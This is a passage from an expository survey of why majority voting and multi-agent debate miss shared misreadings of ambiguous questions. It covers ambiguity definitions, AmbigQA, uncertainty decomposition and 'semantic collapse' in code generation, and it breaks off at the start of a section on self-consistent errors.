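# Shared misreadings of ambiguous questions: why voting and debate miss them, and how to count them in error analysis

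## Voting and debate as ways to correct a model's answers

A language model can give a wrong answer because it lacks a fact or draws a faulty inference, or because it answers a different question from the one the person had in mind. *What Is a Clarification?* (Tang, Tomov and colleagues, 2026) gives the example "Who voiced the snake in The Jungle Book?" Sterling Holloway voiced the snake in Disney's 1967 animated film, and Scarlett Johansson did in the 2016 remake. The question doesn't specify which film, so it has at least two readings, where a reading is one definite meaning that fixes what counts as a correct answer. If the person asking has just watched the remake, "Sterling Holloway" is the wrong answer.

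Some methods correct a model's answers by generating several and comparing them. Self-consistency takes a vote among the answers. In multi-agent debate, several copies of a model receive one another's answers and then answer again. Both methods rely on agreement, so they have trouble with a shared reading, where all or nearly all of the answers are based on the same interpretation of the question. If the person intended a different reading, the answers can agree completely and still be wrong.

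### How a model samples an answer

A model writes an answer one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. *Read the Room Before Your Model Generates* (Kong and Lin, 2026) describes the steps. The model computes a score for every token in its vocabulary, based on the question and the tokens already written. A function called softmax turns the scores into probabilities. The program draws one token at random according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and starts again.

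Temperature is a number by which the program divides every score before it applies softmax. If $z_v$ is the score of token $v$ and $T$ is the temperature, the probability that $v$ comes next is

$$\Pr(v) = \frac{\exp(z_v/T)}{\sum_u \exp(z_u/T)}$$

where the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. A temperature below 1 widens the gap between likely and unlikely tokens, and a temperature above 1 narrows it.

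Suppose an answer to the snake question begins with "In the", and the next token can only be "1967", with a score of 6, or "2016", with a score of 2. The model writes "2016" in about 1.8% of samples at temperature 1, 0.3% at 0.7, and 12% at 2. Because the model computes each token from the text so far, an answer that opens with "In the 1967 film" will very probably go on to name someone from that film's cast. The first few words can therefore settle the reading before the model has written any reasoning that could differ between samples.

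At temperature zero, the program always takes the highest-scoring token, so repeated runs give the same answer. Orly, Shem-Ur and Oz (2026) point out in *One Temperature to Rule Them All?* that the model therefore solves a given question either every time or never. They tested four models, typically drawing 1,500 samples per question at each of 16 to 38 temperatures. For one common group of questions, the answer at temperature zero was wrong, but the model often answered correctly at a slightly higher temperature, which adds a little randomness. Repeated sampling works best on these questions.

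Raising the temperature adds randomness, but at high temperatures the chance of solving a question falls towards zero and text quality drops. Kong and Lin tested Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small model with public weights, on AlpacaEval, which measures how often a judge prefers a model's responses to reference responses. The model's win rate was 25.7% at temperature 0.7 and 8.6% at 1.5. According to Orly and colleagues, most practitioners use a single fixed temperature. If that temperature is moderate, the model will still rarely answer from an unlikely reading of the question.

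### How a benchmark scores an answer

A benchmark is a fixed set of questions with an answer key, the list of answers that count as correct. *Talk Isn't Always Cheap* (Wynn, Satija and Hadfield, 2025) states the usual assumption that each question has one true answer and that a model's accuracy is the share of questions on which it gives that answer.

Software usually does the comparing. Orly and colleagues checked the final answer on mathematics problems and the chosen option on multiple-choice questions. For programming tasks they ran unit tests, short checks of whether code behaves as it should. In *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023) scored one set of general-knowledge questions by exact match, which requires the answer to be identical to the key's.

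All of these procedures evaluate only the final answer. If the key for the snake question lists only Scarlett Johansson, "Sterling Holloway" and an invented name both score zero, even though Sterling Holloway is correct for a different film.

### Self-consistency

Wang, Wei and colleagues (2022), in *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models*, started from chain-of-thought prompting, in which the prompt contains a few worked examples and the model writes out its reasoning before it answers. Until then researchers had mostly combined this with greedy decoding, that is, temperature zero and one line of reasoning per question. Self-consistency replaces the single line with many:

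1. Prompt the model with the worked examples and the question.
2. Sample a number of responses at a temperature above zero. Wang and colleagues drew 40 per question, at 0.5 or 0.7 depending on the model.
3. Extract the final answer from each response and return the most frequent one.

Given $m$ responses with final answers $a_1, \dots, a_m$, the method returns the most common answer, which is the $a$ that maximises $\sum_{i=1}^{m} \mathbb{1}(a_i = a)$.

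The method was meant to remove errors that occur in one line of reasoning but not in most others. In one of the paper's examples, a cyclist on a 60-mile trip stops after 20 miles and again 15 miles before the end, and the model has to find the distance between the stops. With greedy decoding, Google's PaLM-540B subtracted only the first 20 miles and gave 40. Two sampled responses reached the correct answer, 25, by different calculations. Wang and colleagues hypothesized that correct reasoning tends to reach the same answer by several routes, while mistakes lead to different wrong answers and split the vote. On GSM8K, a benchmark of grade-school mathematics problems, voting raised PaLM-540B's accuracy from 56.5% to 74.4%.

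They also found that the share of responses agreeing with the winning answer closely tracked accuracy on GSM8K, and suggested using it as a measure of the model's confidence. Many later uses of agreement rely on this idea, but it is weaker when a question has several readings. If a response states which film it is about, it does so in its reasoning, which the third step discards, leaving only a list of names.

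### Multi-agent debate

Du, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Improving Factuality and Reasoning in Language Models through Multiagent Debate*, were concerned with false facts and with unjustified jumps in reasoning. Their method lets each copy of the model, which they call an agent, inspect the others' work:

1. Each agent answers the question separately.
2. Each agent receives the other agents' responses, including their reasoning, with an instruction to take them into account and give an updated answer.
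3. The second step repeats for a fixed number of rounds. Du and colleagues mostly used three agents and two rounds.

The agents usually converge on one answer. In the version that Wynn and colleagues formalize, a majority vote among the agents' last responses decides the final answer. Prompts that encouraged agents to hold on to their own solutions led to longer debates and better final answers.

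Unlike a vote, debate can produce a correct answer that no model gave at first. In one example, ChatGPT and Bard, a Google model, worked on a problem about a 200 GB download at 2 GB per minute. The download breaks off at 40%, the computer takes 20 minutes to restart, and the download starts over from the beginning. ChatGPT first answered 120 minutes and Bard 100, and both were wrong. After reading Bard's response, ChatGPT added the 40 lost minutes, the restart and a full 100-minute download, and got the correct answer, 160 minutes. Because the first two answers differed, ChatGPT had a discrepancy to work on.

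The results were similar for factual questions. When the underlying model was uncertain of a fact, different agents tended to give different answers, and after debating they agreed on one that was more often accurate. When all the agents gave the same answer from the start, Du and colleagues found it very difficult to get any of them to change it.

On 100 GSM8K problems, debate scored 85%, against 81% for a majority vote of three agents and 77% for a single agent. Huang and colleagues repeated the test on all 1,319 problems and gave voting the same number of responses as debate. With nine responses, voting scored 88.2% and debate 83.0%. They concluded that debate is best understood as another way to reach consistency among responses, with the models choosing the answer instead of a vote count.

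"Debate" can also mean an adversarial contest. Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, proposed a contest between two agents with a human judge. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, ran contests of this kind, assigning a true statement to one debater and a false one to the other. Du and colleagues' debate has no judge or assigned sides, so a second answer comes up only if an agent happens to propose it.

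### Nine answers about one film

Suppose a person who has seen the 2016 remake asks the snake question, and the program samples nine responses. The responses below are made up for illustration.

| Sample | Reasoning | Final answer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The snake in Disney's 1967 film is Kaa. Sterling Holloway voiced him. | Sterling Holloway |
| 2 | Kaa hypnotises Mowgli in the 1967 cartoon. The actor was Holloway. | Sterling Holloway |
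| 3 | Holloway gave the 1967 Kaa his hissing lisp. | Sterling Holloway |
| 4 | Jim Cummings voiced Kaa in the 1967 animated film. | Jim Cummings |
| 5 | The 1967 cast includes Holloway as Kaa the python. | Sterling Holloway |
| 6 | Kaa sings "Trust in Me" in the 1967 film, in Holloway's voice. | Sterling Holloway |
| 7 | The film came out in 1967, with Holloway as the snake. | Sterling Holloway |
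| 8 | Disney's 1967 snake is Kaa, and Holloway played the part. | Sterling Holloway |
| 9 | In the 1967 animation, Kaa's voice is Sterling Holloway's. | Sterling Holloway |

Holloway wins by eight votes to one. Sample 4 is factually wrong, because Cummings voiced Kaa in the 2003 sequel, and the other samples outvoted it, as Wang and colleagues intended. Agreement is 89%, which indicates high confidence on their measure, but the person who asked still has the wrong name.

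Debate does no better here. Suppose three agents begin with samples 1, 4 and 7. In the second round, the agent that named Cummings reads two responses naming Holloway, accepts that Cummings belongs to the sequel, and changes its answer. The other two repeat theirs and note that everyone now agrees. The agents have correctly settled who voiced Kaa in 1967, but none of them has mentioned the 2016 film. No first response brought it up, and in their published prompts, Du and colleagues ask the agents to use or examine one another's solutions, but not to consider what the question means.

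The model may well have the missing fact, though the nine samples give no sign of it. Tang and colleagues observe that one model may have information about both films while another has information about only one. If the question included the words "the 2016 film", a model with information about both could answer "Scarlett Johansson" straight away.

Du and colleagues explain the appeal of agreement with a triangle whose sides are 3, 4 and 5. A student can find its area by noticing the right angle, or by using the law of cosines to work out an angle first. If the two results match, the student has good reason to trust the calculation. But both calculations start from the same understanding of what the problem asks, and so do the nine samples. Their agreement supports the claim that Holloway voiced the 1967 snake, but it doesn't test whether the question was about the 1967 film. If the person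 had meant that film, the model would have received exactly the same words and the expected vote would have been the same, so the count can't show which film the person meant.

If agents disagree about how to read a question, the transcript at least shows the disagreement. In a question from another of Du and colleagues' debates, a woman reports an audience of 48 and a friend replies that she has overstated the number by 20%. One agent took the 20% as a share of the true audience and got 40, which is correct. The other took it as a share of the reported 48 and got 38.4. By the second round the first agent had dropped the correct reading and both had settled on 38.4, which they then rounded to 38. Both readings are still visible in the transcript. In the snake debate, the only recorded disagreement is about Jim Cummings, so the transcript doesn't show a second reading of the question.

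## What counts as an ambiguous question and what counts as a misreading

Two people asked "Where is the Colosseum?" may answer "Rome" and "Italy", and both are right. If they are asked "What is the capital of Georgia?", one may answer "Tbilisi" and the other "Atlanta". Each city is the capital of a place called Georgia, but no single place has both as its capital, so the two people must have understood the question differently. *Diversity is Not Ambiguity* (Lee, Park and colleagues, 2026) bases its definition of ambiguity on this difference between the two questions.

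By their definition, a question is ambiguous if it has two valid answers that cannot both be true under a single interpretation. In other words, it has at least two reasonable readings whose correct answers conflict. A question whose valid answers are all compatible is unambiguous, however many it has. The intended reading is the one the asker had in mind or, in a benchmark, the one the answer key assumes. Answering the question under any other reading is a misreading, which can happen even when the question is clear.

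### When two answers conflict

Lee and colleagues sort questions into four classes, two ambiguous and two unambiguous. Some ambiguous questions are visibly incomplete, such as "what is the" or "who sings this". Others are well formed, and a reader needs to know something about the world to see the ambiguity. For example, "What does Billy Preston play?" looks clear to anyone who has heard of the musician (piano) but not the athlete (basketball). Unambiguous questions are either closed, with one fact or a limited set of facts as the answer, or open, with any number of compatible answers, like "How should I organize my desk?"

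When labeling real questions, Lee and colleagues assigned two answers to the same interpretation if one response could include both without making either incorrect, irrelevant or misleading. Several filming locations for the same film share an interpretation because they form a list. The peak, state and country where the oldest bristlecone pine grows also share one, because they describe the same place in more or less detail.

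The test works only on bare answers. "Sterling Holloway in the 1967 film and Scarlett Johansson in the 2016 film" is a good response to the snake question, and both names are right. But it answers two questions, because it ties each name to a film. Without those labels, a listener who had only one film in mind would get a wrong name.

Two readings can also lead to the same answer. The snake in *The Jungle Book* is called Kaa in both films, so a model asked for its name can answer for the wrong film and still be right. Lee and colleagues don't count such questions as ambiguous, since a system can answer them without finding out which reading the person meant. A model that answers for the wrong film has still misread the question, but checking its answer against a key can't reveal the misreading.

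Two of the paper's authors independently labelled 150 questions and agreed on 88% of them. That is high for this kind of judgement, but they were applying their own definition, and 50 of the questions were visibly incomplete.

### AmbigQA and the disambiguated rewrite

A disambiguated rewrite is a version of a question that explicitly states one reading and allows no other. The idea comes from *AmbigQA* (Min, Michael and colleagues, 2020), which started from NQ-Open, a benchmark of real Google searches with answers from Wikipedia. At the time, researchers assumed that each such question had one clear answer. One of the searches was "When did harry potter and the sorcerer's stone movie come out?" The film premiered at the Odeon Leicester Square in London on 4 November 2001 and reached cinemas on 16 November. One rewrite adds "at the Odeon Leicester Square" and the other adds "in cinemas",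 so each has one date as its answer.

Min and colleagues built their dataset of 14,042 questions in two stages:

1. Paid workers searched English Wikipedia for every plausible answer to a question. If they found more than one, they wrote a rewrite for each, changing the original as little as possible.
2. Other workers checked the results, and either approved them, rejected them or combined the valid parts into a new list.

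For each question in the development and test sets, two workers gave answers in the first stage and one worker checked them in the second. The checker skipped the question if the two workers' answers matched exactly, which happened in 37% of cases. Each training question went to a single worker, with no check.

About 51% of the development questions and 56% of the test questions had more than one answer, and 16% of the test questions had four or more. The share with more than one answer was 47% in the training set, presumably because one worker alone finds fewer answers. Among 100 questions the researchers examined, the most common source of ambiguity was a reference to an event (39%). For example, a question about when Meredith and Derek marry in the television series *Grey's Anatomy* could refer to their informal marriage in season 5 or their legal one in season 7.

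Five annotators had answered each NQ-Open test question, and two annotators gave the same answer only 49.2% of the time on average. Min and colleagues attribute this largely to ambiguous questions. However, they compared the answers as strings of text, so "Michael Jordan" and "Michael Jeffrey Jordan" would count as a disagreement. The disagreement rate therefore overstates how often annotators interpreted a question differently.

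Even people who are looking for second readings miss some. Min and colleagues compared answer lists from pairs of first-stage workers and found an average F1 score of 60.8, where 100 means that two lists match completely. After checking, the workers' lists scored 89.0 against the researchers' own lists on a sample of 50. Many of the ambiguities became apparent only after someone read the relevant Wikipedia pages.

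AmbigQA required only that a rewrite be a small edit with one answer. Tang and colleagues set three conditions. First, a rewrite must have exactly one answer. Second, that answer must also be a valid answer to the original question. "Who voiced Mowgli in the 1967 animated film The Jungle Book?" has one answer, but it fails this second condition. Third, rewrites with the same answer count as equivalent, even if their wording differs. Each valid answer therefore corresponds to exactly one group of equivalent rewrites, provided that someone can write at least one rewrite for it. This makes readings easy to count, but it treats two different meanings as one whenever they have the same answer.

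### Cases on the border

The table applies these rules to some harder questions. The verdicts are those of the source named in the last column.

| Question | Possible answers | Ambiguous? | Reason | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is red bell pepper a fruit or vegetable? | Fruit in botany, vegetable in cooking | Yes | Both classifications are in ordinary use | Tang and colleagues |
| When did the Ottoman Empire take over Palestine? | Two dates | Yes | "Take over" fits two historical events | Tang and colleagues |
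| Who landed the first quad jump in figure skating? | First person, first woman | No | "Woman" adds a restriction | Tang and colleagues |
| When did the Winter Olympic Games begin and where? | A date and a place | No | The question has two parts | Tang and colleagues |
| Where is the oldest bristlecone pine tree located? | Peak, state, country | No | All three describe one place | Lee and colleagues |

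The skating question picks out one person without the extra word, but the snake question doesn't pick out anyone until the asker or the answerer settles on a film. This is why the two cases differ, even though "in the 2016 film" is also a restriction.

The sources don't always agree on which questions are ambiguous. For "Who sings the song what a beautiful name it is?", Min and colleagues list two readings, one asking for the group (Hillsong Live) and the other for the lead singer (Brooke Ligertwood). Under Lee and colleagues' rules, a band and its vocalist are two aspects of one answer, so the question would be unambiguous.

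Researchers also disagree about questions whose answers change over time. For "When does the new family guy season come out?", Min and colleagues had workers write versions of the question for up to three recent seasons. Tang and colleagues hold that "latest" has one answer and that adding a year changes the question. Lee and colleagues left most such questions out. Of the 100 questions that Min and colleagues examined, 13 depended on the date, so the choice of rule noticeably changes how common ambiguity appears to be.

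Vagueness needs separate treatment. *Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs* (Gur-Arieh, Wang and Fazelpour, 2026) distinguishes ambiguous terms, which have several distinct meanings, from vague terms, which have one meaning with an unclear boundary. "Tall" is vague because no particular height makes a person tall. "Harmful" is both ambiguous and vague. It can refer to physical, emotional or reputational harm, and even after a reader has chosen one of these, it can be unclear whether a given case qualifies. A list of readings can cover the meanings of "harmful", but not every place where someone might draw the line.

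Huang, Barlacchi and Pezzelle (2026), in *Who is the richest club in the championship?*, use the broader category of underspecified questions, which includes vague ones. A question is underspecified if a reader cannot settle on one interpretation without further context. Their examples include "When was the last time the Giants went to the playoffs?", which could be about football or baseball, and a request for the "best" smartwatches, which gives no standard for "best". Using a model as a classifier, they labelled as underspecified 15.9% of a sample from the quiz benchmark TriviaQA and 53.4% of FRAMES, a benchmark of questions that combine several facts. These shares are rough, because the classifier matched expert labels on only 77% of a test set. They chose the classifier by comparing several models on two sets of labelled questions. They left AmbigQA out of the larger set, partly because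 its annotators had applied inconsistent thresholds for what counts as ambiguous. In the smaller set, they included only uncontroversial AmbigQA examples that they had checked themselves.

### World ambiguity and model ambiguity

Everything so far treats ambiguity as a property of the question. Tang and colleagues argue that it also depends on who is answering. They call the set of all correct answers that a question $x$ admits its world answer support, $\mathcal{W}(x)$. The model-realizable answer support, $\mathcal{M}(x)$, contains the members of that set that a particular model can produce:

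$$\mathcal{M}(x) = \{\, y \in \mathcal{W}(x) : p(y \mid x) > 0 \,\}$$

Here $p(y \mid x)$ is the probability that the model answers $y$. A language model gives almost every string some tiny probability, so in practice "greater than zero" means large enough to matter. World ambiguity is the number of answers in $\mathcal{W}(x)$, and model ambiguity is the number in $\mathcal{M}(x)$.

For the snake question, considering just the two films, the world set is always

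$$\mathcal{W}(x) = \{\text{Sterling Holloway}, \text{Scarlett Johansson}\}$$

If a model has learned about both films and their casts, $\mathcal{M}(x)$ contains the same two names. If it has learned about only the 2016 film, $\mathcal{M}(x) = \{\text{Scarlett Johansson}\}$, and if it has learned about neither, the set is empty. Tang and colleagues recommend asking which film the person means when the set has two names, giving the name when it has one, and declining to answer when it is empty.

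The model that has information only about the remake cannot detect that the question is ambiguous. If the person meant the 1967 film, the missing information causes both a reading error and a knowledge error. Telling the model to consider other meanings won't produce Holloway's name, and neither will rewriting the question to mention the 1967 film.

Models often can't reliably produce every valid answer to an ambiguous question, even when each reading is spelled out. Tang and colleagues gave models the disambiguated rewrites of questions from AmbigQA and counted an answer as realizable if the model returned it in at least nine out of ten attempts. Larger models could produce more of the valid answers, but even the strongest fell well short of the full set on average.

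The formula concerns the answers a model gives to the original question, but the experiment used rewrites of it, and this difference matters for shared readings. A model may reliably answer "Scarlett Johansson" when the question mentions the 2016 film and almost never otherwise. That answer counts as available to the model in the experiment, yet nine samples of the original question could all name Holloway. Tang and colleagues acknowledge that a model may be able to answer a reading once someone specifies it but still be unlikely to propose it. They also point out that their sets leave out readings a model can recognise but not answer. A model might identify the 2016 remake without being able to name its cast, and it could still reply with a question about which film the person meant.

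Models can often recognise that a question is ambiguous but answer it anyway. *Knowing but Not Showing* (Su and Cardie, 2026) tested ten older models, including GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, on 1,000 AmbigQA questions. When asked directly whether a question was ambiguous, most models recognised 60% to 80% of the ambiguous ones, though they also called many clear questions ambiguous. When just given the questions, the models typically answered more than 95% of the time. Even the models most inclined to ask for clarification did so on only about 5% of the ambiguous questions.

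Newer models can do better, at least when they are shown the alternatives. In *Right Numbers, Wrong Questions*, Yadav, Devadiga and colleagues (2026) tested models on questions about Indian mutual funds. Each fund comes in two versions, called plans, which hold the same investments but charge different fees. When the prompt or a tool's results included labelled figures for both plans, in every answer the researchers could reliably classify, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol pointed out that the question didn't specify a plan. Nearly all the answers that silently chose one plan came from five other current models.

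### Uncertainty about the question and uncertainty about the answer

A model can be unsure what a question means, unsure of the answer, or both. Cole, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Selectively Answering Ambiguous Questions*, explain the difference with an idealised system that works in two steps. It first translates the question into a formal query, which they call a denotation, and then runs the query on a database. If the system is unsure which query to write, it has denotational uncertainty. If it has the query but the database is incomplete, it has epistemic uncertainty. For a question $q$, an answer $a$ and possible denotations $d$,

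$$P(a \mid q) = \sum_{d} P(a \mid d)\,P(d \mid q)$$

The factor $P(d \mid q)$ describes uncertainty about the meaning, and $P(a \mid d)$ describes uncertainty about the answer once the meaning is fixed.

Suppose a model takes the snake question to be about the 1967 film with probability 0.95 and the 2016 film with probability 0.05. For the 1967 film it names Holloway with probability 0.9 and Jim Cummings with probability 0.1, and for the 2016 film it always names Johansson. The overall probability that it answers Holloway is 0.95 × 0.9 = 0.855. The probability is 0.095 for Cummings and 0.05 for Johansson.

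Suppose another model is asked specifically about the 1967 film, has unreliable information about the cast, and gives the same three names with the same probabilities. All of its uncertainty is epistemic. Someone who saw only the final answers could not tell the two models apart, because the sum combines both kinds of uncertainty into one probability for each name.

Current language models don't write out a formal query before answering, so Cole and colleagues could not observe the two factors separately. Using Google's PaLM, they found that the probabilities the model assigned to its answers were somewhat useful for judging epistemic uncertainty but not for detecting denotational uncertainty. They also tried to predict which AmbigQA questions the annotators had labelled ambiguous. Their best method was right 58% of the time, compared with 53% for calling every question ambiguous.

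One explanation Cole and colleagues offer is that all questions are ambiguous to some degree. The usual answer to "Where is the world cup going to be?" is a country, but a fan who lives there may want to know the cities. They conclude that ambiguity depends on both the question and its interpreter. Low denotational uncertainty in a model is therefore weak evidence that a question is clear. A model that always takes the snake question to be about the 1967 film has almost no such uncertainty, even though the person may have meant the remake.

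### Four kinds of wrong answer

An evaluator who knows only that an answer differs from the expected one can't tell which of four situations applies, and they need different remedies.

The question may be ambiguous, and the model may answer under a reading the asker didn't intend. Yadav and colleagues find five defensible readings of "What are the returns of HDFC Flexi Cap Fund?", depending on the plan, the period and how the investor puts in money. The correct figures range from 13.66% to 15.67% a year. A model that quotes one of them without saying which reading it chose has made no factual mistake, so a check against the fund's records will pass it. Yadav and colleagues apply the idea of conflicting answers to numbers by counting an unspecified detail as an ambiguity only if changing it would move the answer by more than the precision of the reported figure.

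A model can also misread a clear question. In "Which bank of the Seine is the Eiffel Tower on?", the word "bank" has two senses but only one fits, so a reply about a financial institution would be a misreading. The agent in Du and colleagues' debate made a subtler mistake of the same type when it took 20% of the reported audience instead of the true audience. Sometimes the model understands the question but misreads its data. Yadav and colleagues asked GPT-4.1 for the net inflow into a category of funds and supplied a record whose "growth" field held the month's change in assets. The model reported that change as the net inflow, so its answer was 2.9 times too high.

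Other requests leave out something that nobody could infer. *LHAW* (2026), a paper about long tasks for AI agents, separates requests with several valid interpretations, each of which leads to a complete answer, from requests that can't be fulfilled until someone supplies the missing information. "What's my IP address?" is the second kind if the model has no access to the person's connection. Listing the possible addresses would be useless, although listing two actors would answer the snake question for most people.

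Whether a fact is beyond reach depends on what the model can look up. One of Yadav and colleagues' test questions was how much money an investor would receive from selling a fund holding. The investor lived outside India, so the fund would withhold tax and pay out 536,350 rupees instead of 552,835. The question didn't mention residency, but the investor's profile recorded it, so a model with access to the profile should have got the amount right. When the researchers removed residency from the profile, Gemini 3.1 Pro, which they had chosen because it failed in earlier trials, answered as if the investor lived in India. It could have asked where the investor lived, or given both amounts and said when each applied.

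Finally, the model may have read the question sensibly while the answer key depends on an odd reading. The question in the title of the paper by Huang, Barlacchi and Pezzelle, about the richest club in the championship, comes from the Natural Questions benchmark. The key gives Manchester City, and GPT-4o answered Leicester City. In English football the Championship is the division below the Premier League, and Manchester City has not played in it since 2002, so the key makes sense only if "championship" means something else. For a TriviaQA question about the composer of "The Wedding March" (or "Here Comes The Bride"), the key lists only Mendelssohn, although "Here Comes the Bride" is the popular name for a chorus by Wagner. Gemini 2.5 Flash answered Wagner and got no credit.

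### Whose reading decides

Suppose again that a person who has seen the remake asks the snake question and a model replies "Sterling Holloway". The answer is wrong if graded by what the asker meant, but right if graded against a key whose annotator had the 1967 film in mind. It is also right if the grader accepts any reasonable reading.

The argument for going by what the asker meant is that an answer to a different question doesn't help them. *Evaluation Paradigms in Question Answering*, by Rodriguez and Boyd-Graber, distinguishes research that aims to build more intelligent systems from research that aims to serve users. For the latter, what the user wanted is the obvious standard. But the asker's meaning may be unrecorded or incomplete. Someone who types a search usually believes it contains enough detail, as Cole and colleagues note, and has no answer in mind to compare with. The person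 who asked when the Harry Potter film came out may never have thought about the difference between a premiere and a general release. In that case they intended neither reading, and either date might have satisfied them.

In some settings the asker also lacks the authority to settle the meaning. Gur-Arieh and colleagues discuss judges who consult language models about the ordinary meaning of legal terms. A judge has to justify an interpretation publicly, and others can contest it, so the judge's private intent in asking the question can't determine which answer is correct.

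Annotators' readings are more practical to use because they are on record, software can apply them to thousands of answers, and two research groups using the same answer key will get comparable scores. But an annotator working from someone else's search has to guess what it meant, just as the model does. The low agreement on NQ-Open suggests that a different annotator would often have produced a different key, even after allowing for differences in wording.

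Accepting any reasonable reading is fairer to the answerer. Boyd-Graber and Börschinger, in *What Question Answering can Learn from Trivia Nerds*, compare question-answering benchmarks to trivia tournaments and argue that researchers have ignored what tournament organisers know about running a fair contest. A contestant who correctly answers a reasonable reading of a badly worded question can fairly complain if the judges reject the answer. It is just as unfair to mark a model wrong when it could not have known which film the annotator meant. But this standard gives full marks for "Sterling Holloway" to a system that never considers the 2016 film, so a high score is weak evidence that people got what they wanted.

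Cole and colleagues used prompts that encouraged PaLM to state an interpretation before answering an ambiguous question, then scored its answers in two ways. Loose matching accepted an answer that was correct for any of the listed readings. Strict matching required it to be correct for the listed reading closest to the interpretation PaLM had stated. PaLM scored 44.8% under loose matching and 41.9% under strict matching on AmbigQA, and 35.7% and 29.1% on SituatedQA questions that left out a date. Strict matching can detect when a model states one reading and answers another, but not when it states and answers the same wrong reading, because neither dataset records what the original askers meant.

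## How often repeated samples settle on the same reading

The nine answers about the snake were invented. How often real samples agree on one reading is easiest to measure with computer programs, because researchers can run two programs on the same inputs and see whether the outputs differ. Richter and Papadakis (2026), in *Underspecification does not imply Incoherence*, did this to check an assumption behind several programming tools, that an unclear task produces programs that disagree. ClarifyGPT, for example, samples several programs for a task and asks the user a question only if they behave differently.

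Repeated samples for an underspecified request often agree. Richter and Papadakis use the term "semantic collapse" for cases where all the samples behave the same way, so only one reading appears.

### Benign and detrimental collapse

Task 294 in MBPP, a benchmark of short Python problems, asks for a function that finds the maximum value in a list mixing numbers and text. The description doesn't define "maximum" for such a list. Given 3, 4.5, 2 and "apple", a function that compares all the numbers returns 4.5, one that compares only whole numbers returns 3, and one that compares text alphabetically returns "apple". Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently compared all the numbers. Its programs failed because the benchmark's tests require the largest whole number, and nothing in the programs indicated that the task could be read another way.

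Collapse is benign if the single behaviour is the intended one and detrimental if it is not. Someone without the tests can't tell which has happened, because the samples are unanimous either way. Richter and Papadakis detected collapse as follows:

1. Sample one program and keep it for comparison.
2. Sample another program and run both on a set of test inputs.
3. If any output differs, stop and record that the task has not collapsed.
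4. If all the outputs match, go back to step 2. If all $k$ programs in the budget match, record a collapse.

The number of samples limits what this test can establish. Suppose a model departs from its usual behaviour with probability $\epsilon$. The chance that $k$ independent samples all show the usual behaviour is $(1-\epsilon)^k$. To keep that chance at or below $\delta$, the researcher needs

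$$k = \left\lceil \frac{\log \delta}{\log(1-\epsilon)} \right\rceil$$

For $\epsilon = 0.01$ and $\delta = 0.05$, this comes to 299 samples. Richter and Papadakis round it to 300 and estimate that running MBPP's 378 tasks that many times with Claude Sonnet 4.5 would cost over $391. Their default was ten samples. Solving the formula for $\epsilon$ gives $1 - \delta^{1/k}$. If ten programs match, we can therefore be 95% confident only that all other behaviours together have a probability below about 26%. With 25 matching programs, the limit is about 11%. A "collapsed" task in their results is therefore one where a small number of samples produced no second behaviour.

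Researchers tested Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-4.1-mini and Qwen3-32B on the original MBPP tasks and on three altered versions of each, one with an ambiguous description, one with requirements left out, and one with contradictory requirements added. With ten samples per task, all the samples behaved the same way on 50.3% to 73.0% of the altered tasks, depending on the model and the alteration. With 25 samples, the range was 23.8% to 61.6%.

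The size of the drop varied widely between models. For Qwen3-32B on ambiguous tasks, the share fell from 73.0% to 23.8%, so ten samples had missed a behaviour in most of its apparent collapses. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, it fell only from 59.8% to 52.6%. The tools' assumption holds on average, since Claude's programs disagreed 2.79 times as much on underspecified tasks as on the originals. But it fails on individual tasks, where a tool has to decide whether to ask for clarification.

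Detrimental collapse affected 10% to 11% of the original MBPP tasks and 23% to 55% of the altered ones, though Richter and Papadakis elsewhere give 10% to 16% for the originals. They used the benchmark's own test inputs. When they used model-written inputs instead, as a real tool would have to, Claude's rate rose slightly on most of the altered benchmarks.

### Is a unanimous wrong program a misreading?

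Richter and Papadakis describe detrimental collapse as settling on an incorrect interpretation. But a model can understand a task and still write the same faulty program every time. Comparing one model's results on the original and altered descriptions helps distinguish the two causes. The table gives the figures for GPT-4.1-mini at ten samples. The last column is the third divided by the fourth.

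| Altered tasks | Detrimental collapse, original | Detrimental collapse, altered | One behaviour only, altered | Share of unanimous results that were wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MBPP, ambiguous | 11.1% | 23.0% | 50.3% | 46% |
| MBPP, incomplete | 11.1% | 32.3% | 56.1% | 58% |
| MBPP, contradictory | 11.1% | 49.7% | 57.1% | 87% |
| HumanEval, underspecified | 3.0% | 11.0% | 76.2% | 14% |
| LiveCodeBench, underspecified | 32.4% | 31.9% | 53.3% | 60% |

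Only the descriptions changed in the ambiguous MBPP tasks, and the programming needed was the same, so a lack of ability can't explain why detrimental collapse doubled.

LiveCodeBench, by contrast, consists of competition problems, and GPT-4.1-mini failed more than 70% of the originals when given one attempt. Making the descriptions vaguer left detrimental collapse almost unchanged, partly because the problems include example inputs and outputs that make up for missing wording. Most of the unanimous failures there probably come from the model's inability to solve the problems, so the 32% figure for LiveCodeBench in Richter and Papadakis's abstract is poor evidence of shared misreadings.

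Another problem with the contradictory and incomplete tasks is that Richter and Papadakis take the original benchmark's program as the intended one and assume that it remains a feasible reading of the altered description. If a rewrite deletes a requirement or contradicts it with another, a careful human programmer might not be able to recover the intended program either. Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved 85.3% of the original MBPP tasks at least once in 25 attempts, but only 22.0% of the contradictory versions. In some of those failures, as described earlier, the request leaves out something that nobody could infer.

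The ambiguous versions are the fairest test because they were written to allow several plausible meanings. On those, nearly half of GPT-4.1-mini's unanimous results were wrong. The ambiguity is artificial, and real users may be unclear in other ways. But Richter and Papadakis also list twelve tasks from the unaltered benchmark that they judged ambiguous, incomplete or contradictory, including the one about the maximum value.

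### Self-consistent errors in question answering

For ordinary questions, researchers have to compare answers by meaning instead of running them. In *Too Consistent to Detect*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) took a model's answer at temperature zero, then drew 15 more at temperature 0.5. They called a wrong first answer a self-consistent error if all 16 answers meant the same thing, and an inconsistent error otherwise. They counted two answers as equivalent if a language model judged that each implied the other.

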